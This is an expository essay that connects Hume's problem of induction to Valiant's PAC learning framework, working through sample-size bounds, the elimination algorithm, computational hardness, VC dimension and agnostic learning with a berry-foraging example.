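# PAC learning as a narrowing of the problem of induction, and whether heuristic estimators can have a comparable standard

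## Hume's problem and the question that replaced it

The problem of induction is the question of what, if anything, justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A person who has eaten bread a thousand times expects the next loaf to nourish, and a chemist who has tested forty samples of a salt writes down a melting point for all of it. David Hume raised the problem in 1739, and philosophers still disagree about whether it has a solution. Machine learning researchers work on a closely related problem. In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published a definition of successful learning now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Under this definition, we can prove for some kinds of rule that a learner who sees enough examples will probably end up with a rule that is mostly right. The proofs rest on assumptions that Hume would not have accepted without justification.

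### The argument

Hume began with cause and effect in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. People have seen flame and felt heat together many times, so when they see flame again they expect heat. The flame by itself does not imply heat, since anyone can imagine one without the other, so the expectation must come from experience. Hume thought that if people reach this expectation by reasoning from experience, they must rely on the principle that unobserved instances resemble observed ones and that the course of nature "continues always uniformly the same". Commentators call this the uniformity principle.

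1. To get from "every loaf of this kind has nourished" to "the next one will", a reasoner needs the uniformity principle.
2. Arguments are of two kinds. Demonstrative arguments reach conclusions that no one can deny without contradiction; probable arguments draw on experience.
3. No demonstrative argument establishes the uniformity principle. Anyone can conceive of a change in the course of nature, and whatever one can clearly conceive is possible.
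4. No probable argument establishes it either, because every probable argument already presumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Using one here would be arguing in a circle.
5. So no argument establishes the principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next.

Hume anticipated the objection that past loaves show bread has a power to nourish, and that this power guarantees that the next loaf will nourish too. He replied that past experience shows at most that those particular loaves had the power when people ate them. Expecting a new loaf to have it only because it looks the same repeats the original inference.

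Another natural reply, that induction's good record supports it, uses induction to defend induction, and a bad rule can be defended in the same way. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of counterinduction, the policy of expecting whatever has mostly happened to stop happening. A counterinductivist who has nearly always been wrong can use that policy to conclude that they will soon be right.

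Readers usually add a sixth step, that an inference with no chain of reasoning behind it is unjustified, but scholars dispute whether Hume took it. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as asking a psychological question, which mental faculty makes the inference, and answering that it is custom, or habit. The skeptical reading is also fairly recent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, almost no one before the twentieth century thought that Hume had a problem with induction.

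Two weaknesses in the argument matter for learning theory. Step 3 rules out a demonstration that the next loaf will nourish, but not a demonstration that it will very probably nourish if some stated assumption holds. The theorems of learning theory are roughly demonstrations of this second kind. The uniformity principle is also vague, because the future resembles the past in some respects and not in others. For example, someone who has been under forty on every birthday so far has no reason to expect to be under forty on the next one. Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and others conclude that inductive inferences share no single premise, and that each rests on its own more specific assumption. Hume's circle then becomes a regress, in which each assumption needs support from a further induction with its own assumption. Whether a regress is any better than a circle remains open, though Okasha suggests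 it might be. Either way, it makes sense to ask exactly which assumption a given inference uses.

### Three demands

People may want different things from a solution to the problem of induction. Some may want a justification of induction itself, meaning an argument that inductive reasoning is a good way to reach true beliefs and that doesn't itself rely on induction. On the skeptical reading, Hume showed that no such justification is possible.

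People who ask about induction may instead want to know which inductive methods are good. Hume gave advice on this later in the *Treatise*, where he listed eight rules for judging causes and effects. One is that when two similar objects produce different effects, the cause must lie in some respect in which the objects differ. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those pages show hardly any sign of skepticism. An experimenter can follow such rules, and argue about them, without having answered the skeptic. Nelson Goodman's later riddle about which regularities we should project into the future is also a puzzle about choosing methods.

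Or they may want to know when a given method succeeds. For a given kind of source and amount of data, how far off will its conclusions be, and how often? This is a mathematical question, and a theorem can answer it. The theorem will have the form "if the assumptions hold, then the method does this well". It won't establish that the assumptions hold, so a skeptic can accept every theorem of this kind and remain a skeptic. Valiant's definition addresses the question of when methods succeed, which philosophers had begun to turn to decades earlier.

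### Success in the long run

In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from a 1938 book, Hans Reichenbach accepted that no one can prove an inductive conclusion true, either by logic or from experience. But he wrote that Hume "demanded too much" in asking for such a proof. A proof would be sufficient to justify induction, but Reichenbach denied that it was necessary. He gave the example of a physician who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but has reason enough to operate because he knows that nothing else could.

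To apply the idea, Reichenbach had to say what induction is for, and he took its aim to be finding the limits of relative frequencies. Suppose an observer records how often a certain kind of berry makes people ill, and let f(n) be the proportion of illnesses in the first n trials. Reichenbach's rule is to bet, after n trials, that the limit is f(n). If f(n) has a limit p, then for any margin ε there is some number of trials N after which f(n) always stays within ε of p. An observer who follows the rule will therefore come within ε of the truth after finitely many trials and stay there. If the frequencies have no limit, the rule fails, but so does every other method, because there is no limit to find. In *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, Reichenbach compared the situation to Magellan's. To find a passage through the Americas, Magellan had to search along the coast without knowing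 whether one existed.

The argument is valid, but its guarantee is weak. N can be any size, and the observer can't tell whether it has been reached. Reichenbach also conceded that adding to f(n) any correction that shrinks to zero as n grows gives another rule with the same guarantee. A forager who calls every berry harmless for the first ten million trials, and only then consults the record, also meets the standard. Reichenbach preferred the plain rule because it was simpler and, he thought, less risky, but he did not consider the choice very important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wesley Salmon and Laurence BonJour objected that people make inductions in the short run and need a justification for them there. Reichenbach had likened induction to casting a net in unexplored water, and Marc Lange pointed out that this is good advice only if casting carries no risk.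 A forager who wrongly judges a berry harmless could be badly hurt.

Another objection is that a clairvoyant might predict better than any inductive rule. Reichenbach answered that we could establish this only by induction on the clairvoyant's past predictions. He was right, but this shows only that we can use induction to recognise a better method, not that induction is the best method. Gerhard Schurz has since built a defence of induction on that distinction.

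Reichenbach's student Hilary Putnam extended the idea beyond frequencies. Putnam (1961), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski's*, began with decision procedures, which are programs that answer a yes-or-no question and then stop. He loosened the requirements so that the program may change its answer any finite number of times, only its last answer has to be correct, and nobody has to be able to tell which answer is the last. For example, no ordinary procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether that program ever halts. A machine can, however, print "no", run the program, and print "yes" if the program halts. The machine's final answer is always right, and it changes at most once. But while the answer is "no", an onlooker cannot know whether it will change. Putnam called this way of deciding a question "Humean induction".

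Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, illustrates the same standard with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time. A bold ornithologist sees one black raven, conjectures that all ravens are black, and gives up the conjecture only if a raven of another colour appears. A cautious one asserts only what the evidence strictly implies. If every raven is black, the bold ornithologist is right from the start and the cautious one never answers the question. If some observed raven is not black, both reach the right answer. Schulte grants the skeptic that the next raven might always be white. The bold method still reaches the right answer in every case, though the ornithologist may never be certain of having reached it. William James had made this point earlier, remarking that "no bell tolls" when science arrives at the truth.

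The cognitive scientist Mark Gold independently arrived at the same idea while studying how people acquire language. *Language Generation in the Limit* describes a version in which an adversary lists the sentences of an unknown language one by one, and after each sentence the learner guesses the language from a fixed list of candidates. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, every guess is right. Gold proved that no learner can always do this, even when the candidates are the regular languages, which are simple enough for finite-state machines to produce.

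A list that contains an infinite language and all the finite ones shows why. The adversary repeats one sentence of the infinite language until the learner guesses the language that contains only that sentence. It then adds a second sentence, waits for the learner to guess the language of those two, adds a third, and so on. Either the learner at some point never guesses the current finite language, and so fails on that language, or it keeps changing its guess forever and fails on the infinite one.

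So whether success is possible depends on the list of candidates, and any claim of success has to specify that list. Researchers in formal learning theory, the field that grew out of Putnam's and Gold's work, accept this. They judge each inductive method against a particular problem and particular goals instead of looking for a universal method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains. Philosophers disagree about how much this approach helps with Hume's problem. Colin Howson holds that it gives no grounds for any particular inductive inference, while Daniel Steel thinks it solves a significant part of the problem. Howson seems right if solving the problem means justifying induction as such, though the theorems were not meant to provide that justification.

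In practice, a learner needs to know how many ravens are enough, and a guarantee of success in the limit does not provide that number. To promise anything after two hundred observations, a theorist has to accept a small error and a small chance that the sample is misleading, and assume something about where the observations come from.

### Sorting berries

Suppose a forager wants to learn which berries on one hillside are edible. Each berry has features the forager can see, such as colour and diameter. An *example* consists of a berry's features and its *label*, which is either "edible" or "inedible". Someone who knows the plants gives the forager two hundred examples.

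The forager also needs some rules to choose among. One simple set contains every rule of the form "edible if and only if the diameter is more than t millimetres", with one rule for each value of t. This set is the *hypothesis class*, H, and it has the same role as Gold's list of languages.

Each kind of berry turns up with a fixed probability. Small red ones might be common, for example, and large black ones rare. These probabilities make up the *distribution*, D, which the forager does not need to know. But the forager must collect the berries by *independent draws*, meaning that what one berry is like does not affect what the next is like, so the sample can't be two hundred berries from the same bush.

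The *true error* of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a fresh berry drawn from D. Its *training error* is the fraction of the two hundred examples that it mislabels. The forager can calculate the training error but cares about the true error, and the two can differ greatly. A rule that memorises the edible berries in the sample and labels everything else inedible has zero training error, but it will mislabel nearly every fresh edible berry.

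Independence is what lets the forager learn about true error from a sample. Take a single rule, chosen before looking at any berries, whose true error is 10 percent. The probability that it labels twenty independent berries correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 12 percent. For fifty berries it is about half of one percent, so a rule that bad will rarely survive fifty tests. Without independence the multiplication is not legitimate, and the chance of an error on one berry no longer fixes the chance of a clean record on fifty. (A forager who looks at the berries first and then picks the best-looking rule from a large class needs a further argument.)

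Hume's uniformity principle remains in a narrower form, as the assumption that the berries the forager will eat come from the same distribution as the berries in the sample. No theorem establishes that assumption, and any evidence for it would itself be inductive. It can also be false, for instance if the forager crosses into the next valley. The theorist can offer a *relativized guarantee*, a proof of success that holds only relative to stated conditions, here the class H, the distribution D and the number of examples.

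A similar need for a standard arises in mathematics with heuristic estimators. A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity, such as the average output of a neural network, together with an argument about that quantity, and returns a best estimate without requiring a proof. A single estimate can be accurate by luck or inaccurate despite sensible reasoning, so researchers need a definition of success before they can prove that any estimator is good.

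## Valiant's 1984 definition, worked through on a simple class of rules

Reichenbach's observer and Gold's language learner eventually succeed, but neither can tell beforehand how many observations they will need. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) wanted the number of examples to be calculable in advance and the method to run in a reasonable time on a computer. He defined learning as acquiring a program for a task by any means other than explicit programming. People can recognise tables without being able to describe how they do it, and he hoped to find out which skills of this sort a machine could provably learn.

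### The definition and the order of its parts

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the definition in the form that researchers now use. With small changes of notation, a class H is *PAC learnable* if:

A class of rules H is PAC learnable if there is a learner that, for every target rule in H, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, takes m independent examples from D with the target's labels and, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a rule whose true error is at most ε. The number m may depend only on H, ε and δ.

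The *target* is the rule that actually fixes the labels. For the forager it is whatever really separates edible berries from inedible ones.

The definition fixes the learner before the target rule, so nobody can tailor the learner to the target. If they could, any single rule would be trivially learnable. As Pitt and Valiant point out in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, the learner could have the answer built in and give it without examining any berries. The forager therefore has to commit to a method that works for every rule in the class.

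"Every target in H" means that the forager needs no opinion about which rule is likely to be true. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a probability for each rule before any evidence arrives. Aaronson, in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 15*, describes the class as a replacement for the prior. The theorist assumes the worst case within a stated set of possibilities and asks to do reasonably well anyway, which Aaronson describes as taking "Murphy's Law as your epistemic axiom". The theorist still has to choose the set of possibilities, so this approach also makes assumptions, though different from the Bayesian's.

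"Every distribution D" means that the forager needn't know which berries are common. This is a demanding requirement because D could be very strange, but D also determines how much each mistake counts. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, observe that a learner can ignore examples that rarely appear in training, because errors on them add almost nothing to the true error.

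Valiant's definition also requires a single m that works for every target and every distribution D, so the forager can calculate m before seeing any examples. This is the main difference from Reichenbach's guarantee, in which N could be different for each sequence of observations.

The probability 1 − δ is over the random draw of the sample. If many foragers each collected m berries and ran the same learner, on average at most a fraction δ of them would end up with a rule whose error exceeds ε. It doesn't follow that one forager, looking at their own rule, should give it a probability of 1 − δ of being good, because they would need a prior to work out that probability.

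In Valiant's own version, the learner received only positive examples, which for the forager would be edible berries. He used a single quantity, 1/h, in place of both ε and δ, though he remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. The learned rule could never give a wrong "yes", and its wrong "no" answers had to be rare. Some of his learners could ask an *oracle*, perhaps a human expert, whether a description they had made up was an example of the concept. He also allowed examples that left some features unspecified. Most later work uses the plainer version above.

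### Why the guarantee needs two tolerances

Suppose that one berry in a million on the hillside is of a certain kind, and that two rules in H disagree only about that kind. A sample of 500 berries will miss it more than 99.9 percent of the time. The learner then can't tell the two rules apart, and whichever rule it outputs will be wrong for one of the two possible targets. Collecting more berries doesn't solve this, because for any sample size m fixed in advance there is a distribution under which the kind is rarer still. So the learner can't guarantee a perfect rule, but it can guarantee an approximately correct one, since a mistake about a one-in-a-million berry adds only one millionth to the true error.

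A sample can also miss a common kind of berry. If a kind makes up 6 percent of the berries on the hillside, 29 percent of samples of twenty will contain none of it. This almost never happens in samples of 500, but the probability is never zero, and when it does happen, even a sensible learner may output a bad rule. The guarantee therefore has to include "probably". Pitt and Valiant likewise distinguish errors on bizarre examples that are too rare to matter from an unlucky run of examples that makes the learner's rule badly wrong.

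Of the two tolerances, δ is much easier to reduce. Servedio describes a general method that runs the learner several times on fresh samples, tests each resulting rule on further examples, and keeps the one that does best. If each run succeeds nine times in ten, three runs all fail only once in a thousand. With enough runs, the method is reliable even for a learner that succeeds in one run out of a hundred.

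Reducing ε is harder, because repeating a mediocre method may give the same mediocre rule each time. Later techniques called *boosting* reduce ε by rerunning the learner on samples that give extra weight to the examples it got wrong before, then combining the resulting rules. This reweighting changes the distribution, so the argument requires a learner that works for every D. Servedio notes that the general result fails when a learner has to succeed only under one particular distribution, such as the uniform one.

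### How many examples are enough

A simple strategy works for a finite class, and the proof is short. The learner collects m examples and outputs any rule in H that labels all of them correctly. Servedio credits the bound to a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth.

1. Call a rule *bad* if its true error is more than ε. A bad rule labels one example from D correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it labels all m correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^m.
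2. There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound*. So the probability that any bad rule survives all m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m.
3. For every ε, 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), so this probability is at most |H|e^(−εm).
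4. To make that no larger than δ, take logarithms and solve for m:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every bad rule has made at least one mistake on the sample. Any rule that still fits is then good enough. At least one rule does fit, because the target is in H and never makes a mistake. (Researchers call this the *realizable* case. The next section takes up the *agnostic* case, in which no rule in H need be perfect, and infinite classes, for which ln|H| is useless.)

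A forager who looks at the berries before picking a rule also needs the union bound. With enough candidate rules, some bad rule will fit the berries by luck. The union bound limits the chance that even one bad rule fits, so it doesn't matter how the forager chooses among the rules that fit.

Now let the forager record twenty yes-or-no attributes of each berry: whether it is red, whether it is soft, whether the stem has thorns, and so on. Let H be the class of *conjunctions*. These are rules that require some attributes to be present and others to be absent, and ignore the rest, such as "edible if and only if soft and not shiny". A conjunction can treat each attribute in three ways, so there are 3^20 of them, or about 3.5 billion. (One more rule, which calls every berry inedible, makes no visible difference to the total.)

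If the forager wants a true error of at most 5 percent with probability at least 99 percent, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01. The natural logarithm of 3^20 is about 21.97 and that of 100 is about 4.61. Their sum is 26.58, and dividing by 0.05 gives 531.5, so 532 examples are enough. There are 2^20 possible descriptions of a berry, a little over a million, so the forager has seen at most about one in two thousand of them.

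The same formula shows what each part of the promise costs.

| Attributes | ε | δ | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 532 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 716 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 971 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2,658 |

Reducing the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only 184 more berries. Doubling the number of attributes squares the number of rules, to about 12 billion billion, but less than doubles the number of examples needed. This is because m grows with the logarithm of |H|, which is roughly the length of the description needed to specify one rule in the class. Accuracy has a larger effect on the number of examples, since cutting the error to a fifth takes five times as many.

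The bound is somewhat loose. A rule with a true error of exactly 5 percent has about a 1.4 in a trillion chance of surviving 532 examples. Multiplying by 3.5 billion rules gives about 0.5 percent, half of what the forager was willing to accept. This gap comes from step 3, without which 519 examples would be enough. The union bound is looser still because it treats every rule as if it might be bad and ignores that similar rules tend to fail on the same berries. With too few examples, the bound is useless. A rule with a true error of 10 percent has only about a 0.5 percent chance of surviving fifty berries, but multiplying that by 3.5 billion rules gives a bound of nearly 18 million, and a probability can't exceed 1.

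### The elimination algorithm

The forager still has to find a conjunction that fits. Trying 3.5 billion rules one by one would be slow even for a computer, but the *elimination algorithm*, which Valiant gave in a more general form, avoids this. It starts with a rule that requires every condition and its opposite, such as both red and not red. No berry can satisfy this rule, so it classifies every berry as inedible. Each time an edible berry turns up, the algorithm removes every condition that the berry fails to meet. When a berry is inedible, the algorithm leaves the rule unchanged.

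Here is a run with five attributes (red, soft, shiny, thorny and clustered), where the target is "soft and not shiny".

| Berry | Label | Conditions struck out | Conditions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, soft, not shiny, thorny, not clustered | edible | not red, not soft, shiny, not thorny, clustered | red, soft, not shiny, thorny, not clustered |
| red, soft, shiny, thorny, not clustered | inedible | none | the same five |
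| not red, soft, not shiny, thorny, clustered | edible | red, not clustered | soft, not shiny, thorny |
| red, soft, not shiny, not thorny, not clustered | edible | thorny | soft, not shiny |

Four berries are enough here because I chose them to be informative; a random sample would usually need more.

The algorithm never strikes out a condition that belongs to the target, because every edible berry meets all of the target's conditions. The learned rule is therefore at least as strict as the target, so it may reject an edible berry but never accepts an inedible one. It also labels every berry in the sample correctly, so the bound applies and 532 examples are enough for twenty attributes.

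All this depends on the target being a conjunction. Suppose instead that berries are edible when they are red or soft. After seeing one edible berry that is red and hard, and another that is soft and not red, the forager strikes out every condition about colour and softness. Once edible berries have varied in the other attributes too, no conditions are left, and the forager's rule calls every berry edible, including the inedible ones. The rule could not make that error when the target was a conjunction.

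Valiant bounded the number of examples needed with a different argument, about an urn of marbles of S types in unknown proportions. The goal is to draw a sample whose types account for all but 1 percent of the marbles. As long as the unseen types make up more than 1 percent of the urn, each draw has more than a 1 percent chance of producing a new type, and a new type can appear at most S times. He proved that after 2h(S + ln h) draws, the unseen types make up less than 1/h of the marbles with probability greater than 1 − 1/h. In the elimination algorithm, an edible berry that strikes out a condition is like a marble of a new type. With forty conditions and h equal to 20, his formula gives 1,720 edible berries. The finite-class bound gives 500 for the same tolerances, but the urn argument shows more directly why learning finishes, because a rule that isn't yet good will probably improve soon.

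### When the rule is hard to find

Valiant also required the learner to run in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of attributes, 1/ε and 1/δ. With a hundred attributes there are about 5 × 10^47 conjunctions, too many for any computer to try. The bound gives 2,290 examples, which the elimination algorithm processes in fewer than half a million checks.

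Other classes have no such shortcut. One example is the class of *three-term DNF* formulas, which are rules that join three conjunctions with "or", such as "edible if soft and not shiny, or red and thorny, or clustered and not red". Over twenty attributes there are at most 3^60 of them, so 1,411 examples are enough for the tolerances used above. But Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that no polynomial-time learner can always output a good rule of this form unless every problem in the large class known as NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which few computer scientists expect.

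The proof turns a known hard problem into a learning problem. Servedio sketches a version that uses graph colouring, the task of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The berries have one attribute for each point. For each point there is an edible berry that has every attribute except that point's, and for each line there is an inedible berry that lacks only the attributes of its two ends.

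If a colouring exists, a three-term rule fits all these berries. Its red conjunction requires the attributes of all the points that aren't red, and the conjunctions for the other two colours are built the same way. A berry that lacks only a red point's attribute satisfies the red conjunction. An inedible berry lacks the attributes of two points with different colours, so every conjunction requires at least one of the missing attributes. Conversely, any three-term rule that fits the berries can be turned into a colouring. If D gives every berry in the collection the same probability and ε is smaller than that, a rule with true error below ε gets every berry right, so a fast learner would reveal whether the network has a colouring.

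This result applies only to a learner that has to write its answer as a three-term rule. Pitt and Valiant also showed that a learner can succeed quickly by using another form. Any three-term rule is equivalent to a list of requirements, each of the form "at least one of these three conditions holds", with one condition taken from each conjunction. If the forager treats each such requirement as a new attribute, the elimination algorithm works again. Over twenty attributes there are 9,920 possible requirements of up to three conditions, so this faster method raises the finite-class bound from 1,411 examples to about 138,000, roughly a hundred times as many.

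Kearns and Valiant showed that this workaround fails for richer classes. Their argument uses public-key cryptography, in which Alice publishes a procedure for encrypting messages but keeps secret the information needed to decrypt them. Eve, an eavesdropper, can encrypt any messages she chooses. Each encrypted message, paired with its original, is a labelled example of the decryption rule. If Eve could efficiently learn that rule in any form that she could use to make predictions, she could decrypt the messages other people send to Alice.

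The decryption rule is not especially complicated, since Alice's computer applies it quickly using the secret. A learner with unlimited time could learn any rule in its class from a modest number of examples, by finding a rule that fits them. Kearns and Valiant refined the idea to cover Boolean formulas, finite automata and a simplified kind of neural network. An efficient learner for any of these would break RSA, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing.

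These results rest on unproved assumptions. Servedio explains that they must, because if P equals NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, then a computer could quickly find a fitting rule in any reasonable class. Such assumptions sometimes fail. In 2014, Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz derived several hardness results from a new assumption about random logic puzzles, which other researchers soon refuted. Daniely and others then recovered many of the results from more standard assumptions.

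Pitt and Valiant point out that their hardness proofs show infeasibility only for particular distributions, and that learning may be feasible for more natural ones. For example, Servedio reports a much faster method for learning large "or"s of conjunctions when all descriptions are equally likely, because long conjunctions are then almost never true and the learner can ignore them. A guarantee for every D is valuable, but requiring one can make a class look harder to learn than it would be under the distributions that occur in practice.

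Gold and Putnam had asked what a learner could find out with unlimited time, and the finite-class bound concerns how much evidence a learner needs. Valiant's definition also limits computing time, which Hume's argument doesn't address. Even in a uniform world, a learner with enough evidence to settle on a good rule may be unable to find it in a feasible amount of time. Valiant concluded that if learners can acquire only fairly simple concepts in one step, a good teacher has to break a complicated concept into simpler ones, name them, and present them in order, much as a programmer would.

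### Where the uniformity principle went

The only part of Hume's principle that remains is the assumption that the sample and the future berries come from the same distribution D. Step 1 of the proof depends on it. A bad rule is likely to make a mistake in training only because the berries it gets wrong are about as common in the sample as they will be later. Suppose all the edible berries on the hillside are thorny and none of those in the next valley are. The elimination algorithm will keep "thorny" as a condition, which causes no mistakes on the hillside but makes the rule reject every edible berry in the valley.

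Goodman's riddle shows how much depends on this assumption. He defined a thing as *grue* if it is examined before some time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Green emeralds examined before t fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. A reader, Wei Dai, asked whether PAC learning solves the riddle or merely assumes it away by taking the data to be independent draws from one distribution. Aaronson replied that a learner has to restrict the class of rules somehow, and that limiting their complexity will exclude grue-like rules once they become complicated enough.

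Dai's suggestion seems more accurate for the simplest grue rule, which is hardly more complicated than "green" when the date is an attribute. If D includes emeralds from after t in any quantity, a large enough sample will contain some, and their colour will show which rule is right. If every sampled emerald comes from before t and the learner wants to predict the colour of later ones, the training and test distributions differ and the theorem doesn't apply. Restricting the class can also exclude grue, but then the preference for green comes from the choice of class.

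Independence is a separate assumption. Aaronson gives the extreme case of a sample that just repeats one randomly chosen example, from which nobody could learn much, however long it went on. The assumption can be relaxed somewhat. He cites work by David Aldous and Umesh Vazirani showing that a kind of PAC learning is still possible when the examples come from a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state.

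In the 1984 paper, Valiant stressed that teacher and learner need to agree only about *natural inputs*, the ones that turn up in practice. He imagined a robot that teaches other robots its way of recognising elephants by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. The robots may end up with programs that give very different results for creatures they will never encounter, but he thought this didn't matter. He also suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations "may be meaningless activities". The mathematics doesn't support a claim that strong. The definition ignores disagreements about inputs that never occur, but this doesn't show that questions about such inputs have no answers.

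Valiant returned to the subject in his 2013 book *Probably Approximately Correct*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends its fifth chapter as an accessible account of how PAC learning relates to the problem of induction. In the book, Valiant named two assumptions that induction needs. The *Invariance Assumption* is that a learner applies a generalisation in a setting not fundamentally different from the one where they formed it. This allows for a changing world. If edibility varies with the season, for example, a forager who has sampled whole years can include the month among the attributes. The *Learnable Regularity Assumption* is that the labels follow some regularity that a learner can find with feasible effort.

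The argument for these assumptions is that learning would be hopeless without them. Servedio remarks that no learner could predict the next berry's label if a fresh coin toss decided each one, and the hardness results show that some regularities are just as unpredictable to a learner with limited time. This argument resembles Reichenbach's defence of induction, which justifies using a method on the grounds that it will succeed if any method can. It has the same limitation, because showing that learners need an assumption doesn't show that it is true.

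According to Philosophy Now's review of the book, *Probably Approximately Correct by Leslie Valiant*, Valiant also argues that deduction is more fragile than learning from repeated experience, because deductive conclusions may be wrong if the underlying theory is wrong, while learning can take place without any theory. This is true in the sense that the elimination algorithm needs no botanical theory. But the figure of 532 examples still depends on an assumption about the berries, namely that their edibility on this hillside follows some conjunction of twenty attributes.

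## Why a class of rules is needed: VC dimension and the no-free-lunch theorem

The bound used to calculate the forager's 532 examples depends on the number of rules in the class, so it does not apply to an infinite class. The forager's threshold rules for diameter form an infinite class, because the cutoff t can be any real number. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) that these rules are still easy to learn.

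Suppose the true cutoff is 8 millimetres, with one strip of diameters just below it and another just above, each wide enough that a fresh berry falls into it with probability ε. If the sample contains a berry from each strip, any cutoff that fits the sample lies inside the strips, and all the berries it mislabels lie in one of them. Its true error is then at most ε. The chance that m berries all miss a particular strip is at most e^(−εm), so the chance that they miss at least one of the two is at most twice that. A sample of ln(2/δ)/ε berries is enough to keep this chance to at most δ. For an error of 5 percent and a confidence of 99 percent, that is 106 berries, a fifth of the figure for conjunctions.

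The relevant count is therefore the number of different labellings of a sample that the rules can produce, rather than the number of rules, because most thresholds agree with one another on any particular sample.

### Shattering

A class H *shatters* a set of m berries if, for each of the 2^m ways to label them, some rule in H gives that labelling. The *VC dimension* of H, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. If H shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

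Thresholds have VC dimension 1. A single berry can be classified as edible or inedible, depending on whether t is below or above its diameter. With two berries of different sizes, no threshold classifies the smaller as edible and the larger as inedible.

Now suppose the forager measures both diameter and sweetness, plots each berry as a point, and draws a straight line with the edible berries on one side. These rules are called half-planes, and their VC dimension is 3. Given three points that don't lie on a line, a straight line can cut off any one of them, or any two, or none. With four points there is always a labelling that no line produces. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three corners. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, because the diagonals cross. (If three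 of the points lie on a line, no half-plane contains the outer two without the middle one.)

VC dimension can exceed the number of adjustable numbers in a rule, although these examples might suggest that the two are always equal. Rules in the sine family have the form "edible if and only if sin(αx) is positive", where x is the diameter and only α is adjustable. Suppose three berries have diameters 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Setting α to 101π labels the first and third edible and the second inedible. Setting it to 111π labels the first inedible too, and 1111π labels all three inedible. Each berry has its own decimal digit in α/π, and changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the berry's label from edible to inedible. The same method works for any number of berries, so the family has infinite VC dimension.

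If a class shatters the forager's sample, some rule in it would have fitted the sample whatever the labels had been, so finding a rule that fits is no evidence that the rule will be accurate on new cases.

### Which classes are learnable

The central theorem of the subject is that a class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Sterkenburg credits the underlying mathematics to a 1971 paper by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and the connection with Valiant's definition to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth in the 1980s.

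A finite dimension is enough because it limits how many ways the class can label a sample. A class of dimension d can label m points in at most roughly m^d ways when m is large, whereas the number of conceivable labellings doubles with each new point. Half-planes can label a hundred berries in at most 166,751 ways, out of about 10^30. The proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, so it involves only finitely many berries. The union bound then applies to the labellings of those berries, so the number of rules no longer matters.

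When some rule in the class is perfect, the number of examples needed is between (d + ln(1/δ))/ε and (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to constant factors. The VC dimension d takes the place of ln|H|. The theorem bounds only the number of examples, not the time needed to find a rule that fits them. For three-term DNF formulas, that search can take too long even though the VC dimension is finite.

### Competing with the best rule in the class

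The setup so far assumes that the target is in H. The forager usually has no reason to be sure of that, and two berries with the same description may differ in edibility. *Agnostic* learning drops this assumption. D is now a joint distribution over descriptions and labels, and the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule whose true error is at most ε more than that of the best rule in H.

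Suppose again that berries are edible when they are red or soft, and that a forager uses only conjunctions. Suppose also that 60 percent of berries are neither red nor soft, 15 percent are only red, 15 percent are only soft and 10 percent are both, and that other attributes are irrelevant. The best conjunction is "edible if and only if red" (or the same with "soft"), which is wrong about 15 percent of berries. With ε at 5 percent, an agnostic learner can guarantee an error of at most 20 percent. If the best conjunction were wrong about 40 percent of berries, the guarantee would be 45 percent, and the learner would still meet the definition of success.

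The elimination algorithm, which calls all these berries edible, is wrong 60 percent of the time. The learner should instead output the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, a method called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). This works if the sample is large enough that every rule's training error is within ε/2 of its true error, a property called *uniform convergence*. The chosen rule's true error is then at most its training error plus ε/2. Its training error is no higher than the training error of the best rule in H, which is at most the best rule's true error plus ε/2. The chosen rule's true error therefore exceeds the best rule's by at most ε, as required.

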